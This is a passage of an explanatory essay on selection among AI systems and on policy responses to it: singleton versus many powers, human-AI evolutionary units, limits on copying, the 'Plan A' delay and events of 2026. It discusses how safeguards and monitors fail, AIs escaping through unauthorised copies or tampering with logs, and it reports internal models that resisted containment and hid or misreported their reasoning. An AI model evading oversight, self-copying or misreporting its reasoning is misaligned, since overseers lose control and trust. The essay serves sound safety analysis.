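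A well-meant mistake could last just as long. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can correct a wrong target only through a rival, and a singleton has none. Bostrom answers that a singleton could allow experiments and step in later if they went wrong. This would keep some variety, but the singleton would still judge the results by its own standards, which may be what needs correcting.

Many competing powers would be much safer than one if the others could contain a bad one, but much more dangerous if a single bad one could ruin the world. Suppose each power has an independent 10 per cent chance of ending up with disastrous aims. A single power then brings a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. With 20 powers, the chance that all of them go wrong is negligible, but the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent.

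The comparison also assumes that the powers fail independently. Millidge points out that AIs could become more alike by sharing parts of their minds directly, much as bacteria exchange genes. If twenty AIs had the same fault, they would offer little more protection than one.

### The case for many centres of power

Supporters of having many competing powers think the good ones can usually contain the bad ones. *Two AI futures to choose from*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, describes two ideas of a safe future. In one, safety comes from a single flawless AI whose builders were both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed. In the other, nearly everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from checks and balances and from systems that can withstand local failures. Naam thinks history supports only the second.

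In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Import AI (2023), a newsletter, reports that he ran nine Twitter polls, and in each, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body. The polls were unscientific, but they suggest that many people would accept a decade's delay to avoid a singleton.

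Buterin's experience of trying to keep Ethereum decentralised made him worry that a balance among many AIs would be unstable. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. He compared this to changing the landscape, since people in mountains can defend their freedom more easily than people on an open steppe. If he is right, better defences would help 19 good powers contain a bad one, and would weaken Bostrom's reason for wanting a singleton.

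Robin Hanson is less troubled by competition than Bostrom is. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes uploaded workers who copy themselves until wages fall to subsistence. They work most of the time, but they make friends, fall in love and mostly find their lives worth living, because they are copies of human beings. Hanson worries more about world government. Large organisations tend to decay as they age, and competitors normally replace them, but nothing could replace a decaying world government.

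Hanson's picture is a real alternative to Bostrom's second scenario, but it is less of an answer to the first, in which competition rewards uploads for taking their minds apart. Hanson's worry about decay applies to a singleton made of people and institutions, but perhaps less to a machine that can check itself for errors.

People may not get to choose between one power and many. Millidge thinks many AIs are more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and no leading developer is far ahead. *All Watched Over* (2026) gives reasons to expect power to concentrate, since more intelligence takes more computing power, data and energy, and AIs therefore run in ever larger data centres that only a few parties can afford.

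Both could be right if a handful of companies or states end up with similar AIs. There would be enough rivals to keep competition going, but too few for most people to have any share of the power.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

A single controlling power would restrain competition among AIs, while many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Evolution has sometimes reduced conflict in a third way, by linking the parties' reproduction. Human cells contain mitochondria, which supply energy and descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Cells and mitochondria now reproduce together, so neither can usually prosper for long by harming the other. Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality.

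*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that a person and an AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual. Selection would then act on the pair, so an AI that damaged its human partner's prospects would also damage its own.

His article includes an experiment showing how outside rules can make selection act on groups. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria in each of 60 separate wells, so that each community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture survived, although green cells still grew faster than red ones.

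Only the rules of the experiment tied the two kinds of bacteria together. Rainey calls such rules scaffolding and thinks a law could provide similar scaffolding for people. The law would require everyone to carry an AI device, and children would receive one with a copy of what their parents' devices had learned. In time, people and AIs might depend on each other so much that the arrangement would continue without the law.

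Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), compares this idea with present AI. Large language models improve through retraining and influence how people live, but they don't reproduce along with their users. The table lists what a joint human-AI unit would need.

| Condition | Does it hold today? |
|---|---|
| Human–AI pairs differ from one another | Partly. AI systems adapt to their users, but millions of people share the same underlying model |
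| The differences affect how many children people have | Plausibly. Apps already influence health, travel and the choice of a partner |
| Children inherit the AI that their parents shaped | Only loosely. Some families pass on phones, apps and subscriptions |
| People and their AIs reproduce together | No. Companies copy and replace AIs whether or not their users have children |

Rainey described the transition as "imminently realizable" in 2023, but in 2026 he called his analysis speculative, which fits the table better. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also finds it unclear how humans and self-copying AIs could enter such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* says Rainey's work clarifies how people could recognise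 a transition.

Speed is another obstacle. In the earlier example of good behaviour that fades, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs fell to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one human generation. To offset this, people with helpful AIs would need about 13 times as many children as people with selfish ones. Selection on human families is far too weak for this, so the law would also have to stop AIs from changing freely or spreading from one person to another, as the walls stopped bacteria from spreading between wells.

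Companies might form joint units with AIs faster than families would. If an AI held a company's knowledge and routines, the owners could copy it to start another company and recruit new staff to work with it. Rainey suggests that markets could then select among combinations of businesses and AIs. He expects such businesses to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

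The human partner might not stay in charge. When the ancestors of complex cells merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. A more hopeful idw press release on an earlier article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg says that in past transitions the parts often lost their autonomy, but the result was more complex and stable forms of life. It adds that the outcome with AI will depend mainly on societies, governments and institutions.

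Evolving as one individual also wouldn't make a person and an AI a single mind. Shi (2026) treats this as a separate question in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* and asks what further organisation a joint mind would need. Selection on the pair could therefore favour whatever helped it reproduce, even if the person enjoyed life less, as in Bostrom's world of endless work.

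Someone would also have to write and enforce the law that ties AIs to families. Rainey fears that a state or a religious group could use inherited devices to steer people towards its own goals. Whoever controlled what the devices passed on would influence every child who received one, which is much of the power that opponents of a singleton don't want anyone to have.

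## Should such systems be built, and under what conditions?

The main choices are to build autonomous AI as fast as possible, to build it with strict limits on copying and competition, to delay it by agreement, or not to build it. Rainey's inherited devices would need a law, Bostrom's eudaemonic minds a tax, and honest AIs an audit. Somebody would have to enforce each of these, as well as any decision not to build autonomous AI.

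### Building as fast as possible

In 1965, Good wanted work on such systems to start early, though he later changed his mind. Matthew Barnett favours acceleration today. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown.

Anyone who wants to build AI at full speed has to believe that many people would die because of a delay and that the delay would make AI little safer. About 620 million people die in ten years. If a superintelligence would have saved them all, a ten-year delay leads to as many expected deaths as a 7.6 percentage point increase in extinction risk. For someone who counts only people now alive, full speed is therefore better only if ten years of safety work would lower the risk by less than that.

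Supporters of rapid development must also think that selection among AIs is mostly harmless, either because customers and regulators will reward good behaviour or because whatever wins would be a worthy successor. But faster development brings more AIs into competition sooner and gives people less time to notice which traits are spreading. Barnett's comparison with aeroplanes also fails for an AI that has copied itself widely, because nobody could take it out of service as they can an aeroplane.

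### Building with limits on copying and competition

Müller and colleagues want to keep the benefits of powerful AI without letting it reproduce freely. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* lists their three proposals: control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they don't favour deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says human control of AI reproduction must also be centralised and "absolute and complete".

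An AI might need permission from a licensing body each time it started a new copy of itself. A national regulator could make data centres refuse unlicensed copies, but every other country with enough computers to run the model would need a similar regulator. Otherwise, copies could move to a country without such rules.

Nobody can make this control absolute. If a million licensed systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an unauthorised copy in a year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Regulators would therefore also need a way to find and destroy escaped copies quickly, since a few copies are much easier to eliminate than many.

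Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that an inspector could apply as part of existing risk checks. It would look for the ingredients of evolution, such as a system's ability to start copies of itself and memories that persist in those copies. They cite Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent already varies and keeps its changes. If it could also rent computers and start copies on them, it would be close to starting a lineage.

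Developers of high-impact agents would have to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and merged models to help investigators trace inherited faults. They could release a system only if it met conditions set in advance.

| Condition for release | What it would guard against |
|---|---|
| The AI can't acquire cloud computers by itself | Copies on machines that nobody assigned to them |
| The AI can't deploy itself without supervision | New versions that no person has approved |
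| Each variant carries a digital signature that someone can revoke | Faulty variants that stay in use |
| The AI runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer | Damage to outside systems |
| An independent party logs risky uses of tools | AIs that tamper with their own records |
| The AI passes shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions | AIs that accept shutdown only in situations they know |

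Auditors could check these conditions, and regulators could block a release that failed them. The conditions suit companies that run their own models. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the signature check and the log, so regulators would have to judge such a model before its developer published it.

Hendrycks expects every safeguard to have weaknesses and recommends using several at once. One would guide an AI's aims through a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for rival moral theories bargain and vote. If people put the chance that utilitarianism is right at 40 per cent, utilitarians get 40 per cent of the delegates. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with happier machines. Kantian delegates would oppose this, and the two sides could agree to keep people and make them happy. Another safeguard, an artificial conscience, is a separate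 module that blocks unacceptable actions before the AI takes them. Other AIs could also inspect the AI's neural network for hidden plans.

Suppose three safeguards each miss a fifth of harmful agents. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of harmful agents get past all three, but if they all miss the same agents, 20 per cent do. Selection pushes the result towards the higher figure, because the agents that get past every safeguard are the ones that leave copies.

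Hendrycks also wants safeguards outside the AI. People could help AIs with different aims form a "Leviathan", a coalition that stops any one of them from seizing control. The coalition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others together, and it would be disastrous if the members combined against people. Hendrycks would also have governments approve new AIs before use, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. But regulators wrote many aviation rules after crashes, and Hendrycks wants AI rules in place before a disaster.

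Hendrycks would also withhold rights from AIs for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to remove badly behaved ones. Sutton, who thinks some AIs might deserve citizenship, would presumably object. Hendrycks partly answers that objection by advising against building AIs that can suffer.

His most demanding request is that companies and countries cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". The other safeguards depend on this cooperation, because a company that pays for them will fall behind rivals that don't.

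### Delaying by agreement

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan for such cooperation. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

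- **Buy time.** Governments ban runaway intelligence explosions but allow steady progress.
- **Make research public.** Companies disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power.

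The United States and China don't trust each other, so each must be able to check on the other. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how this would work:

1. Both countries tell the few companies that make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of the chips.
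3. They move the chips to data centres where each country's auditors can monitor the other's work.
4. They raise the permitted level of AI ability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human experts.
5. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres and have them work on alignment.

Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan needs no world regulator. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

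Plan A would not end selection among AIs. Many companies would sell similar systems, and the number of AIs would double once or twice a year. But people would control the copying in audited data centres, as in the breeder scenario. The plan also limits competition between countries. If two economies started equal and one grew by 150 per cent a year while the other grew by 100 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. A shared limit of one doubling a year would prevent this gap.

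Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch the delay to fifty years. Arms-control agreements often collapse sooner. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might gain a decisive lead after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI, and the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics would keep accumulating.

Supporters of Plan A must believe that AI would become much safer during the delay and that the deal would hold for long enough. They can accept that people would die because of the delay, but far fewer than 620 million, because in their scenario expert-level AIs would already be curing diseases in the 2030s.

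The biggest doubt is whether the deal would ever happen. The planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He also thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent without the plan, and the plan has a 10 per cent chance of being adopted. The overall risk is then:

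0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 50% = 46.5%

This is 3.5 percentage points lower than with no chance of a deal, or about 290 million fewer expected deaths among people now alive. Working for the plan can therefore be worth great effort even though it will probably fail, but nobody should rely on it alone.

Semafor reports that accelerationists dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Another critic asked how much the countries would be agreeing to under the plan. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a reply by a co-author of the plan, says the plan deliberately sets only a few basic rules, and that beyond those rules, countries "just have to muddle through".

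The plan's final step, around 2040, is also risky. Once people are very certain that the AIs have the right aims, they would give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If people were wrong about those aims, they might be unable to take that power back, which is also the main danger of a singleton.

### Not building

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but they hope that enhanced people will one day be able to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that would also stay in force until superintelligence can be developed safely. The paper accepts that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it considers a race to build superintelligence worse.

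Anyone who opposes ever building such systems must believe either that slower routes can meet humanity's needs or that competing AIs would stay dangerous however much safety research people did. They must also believe that a ban can last. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of failing within 34 years and an 87 per cent chance within a century. As computers improved, governments might have to police ordinary laboratories to enforce the ban.

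If more advanced AI were banned, people could still benefit from the AI they already have. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at its present abilities would still change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did.

### If rivals will build anyway

Vinge thought a country that banned automation would only let others gain the advantages first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise argued that nobody can stop AI development, but that democracies can gain time by restricting chip exports.

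One company's restraint would do little on its own to keep such systems from being built. If the leading company is three months ahead and gives up, a rival will probably build a similar AI about three months later. Joint restraint could still help. One country's restraint can also slow another, since Chinese progress, according to Kokotajlo, depends largely on American progress. And a company that joins the race because its rivals are dangerous gives those rivals another competitor to stay ahead of.

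METR found that AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, double about every 3.6 months, so caution can leave a company far behind its rivals. Suppose one company tests each new model for two months before release and an equally capable rival doesn't. The rival's newest model can then handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. If the careful company paused for 16 months, as one of Bostrom's scenarios recommends, the rival's model could handle tasks about 22 times as long.

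If one company abstains from building autonomous AI, customers who want the most capable AI will buy from a rival, and later models are more likely to descend from the rival's products. This competition makes abstaining seem useless, and it also creates the selection pressure that Hendrycks fears. It rewards companies for skipping safety work, even if all their leaders would rather do it.

By September, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes his warning about "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In another essay, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including technical tests like those for aircraft. If the law required two competing companies to test for two months, neither would lose customers to the other by testing.

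Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down. That timing is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but the rules are no less necessary.

### Attempts at restraint in late 2026

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call within a day, Parekh reports, but the US and Chinese governments did not. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called such agreement among the major companies rare and said other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

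On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in support of a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and suggest how to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead.

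The lawsuit's claims are only allegations, but antitrust law and safety do conflict. Antitrust law protects customers by keeping companies in competition, and competition also pressures companies to compromise on safety. A government can avoid the conflict by requiring every company to run the same tests, because the companies then don't have to agree on anything among themselves. The US government can also act quickly. In June, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

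By November, some people inside the companies were also calling for restraint. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

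Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

The companies are also debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. This would stop outsiders from copying them, but it wouldn't end selection during training or guarantee containment. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from unreleased models. Keeping models internal would also widen the gap between the companies and the public, which Plan A is meant to narrow.

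Governments have agreed on much less than Plan A would need. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America. The talks suggest that both governments see a shared danger, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect its chip factories and data centres.

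Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. The AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation in August, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. One interim idea is for the United States to require its companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. A company that now uses half its computing power for research would have to cut its research computing by 60 per cent.

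### Which beliefs favour which course?

The table assumes that competition among AIs would favour harmful traits if people lost control of copying.

| Would a long delay cost too much? | Can people control copying? | Can countries enforce an agreement? | Course favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Build soon under shared limits, with a short pause before launch |
| Yes | Yes | No | Build soon under national limits, and ban self-copying agents |
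| Yes | No | Yes | Agree on a short delay to develop controls, and meanwhile use AI that only answers questions |
| Yes | No | No | Build question-answering tools and defences quickly, and build agents only if waiting is more dangerous than losing control of them |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delay by agreement, then build under limits |
| No | Yes | No | Build slowly under national limits |
| No | No | Yes | Don't build until people can control copying |
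| No | No | No | Don't build, strengthen defences and keep seeking an agreement |

The table omits unrestricted speed because of the assumption about harmful traits. Someone who rejects that assumption and thinks the losses from delay are too great should favour building as fast as possible, whether or not countries can enforce an agreement.

Someone in the fourth row faces the hardest choice, because they expect great harm both from waiting and from building. If rivals are going to release agents anyway, holding back may achieve little, but releasing more agents adds to the competition. Better defences would help whether they build or wait.

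People can also change the answers in the second and third columns. Technology that tracks chips and monitors data centres would make unauthorised copies easier to find and an agreement easier to enforce. Kokotajlo urges engineers to start building this technology now, before governments reach an agreement.
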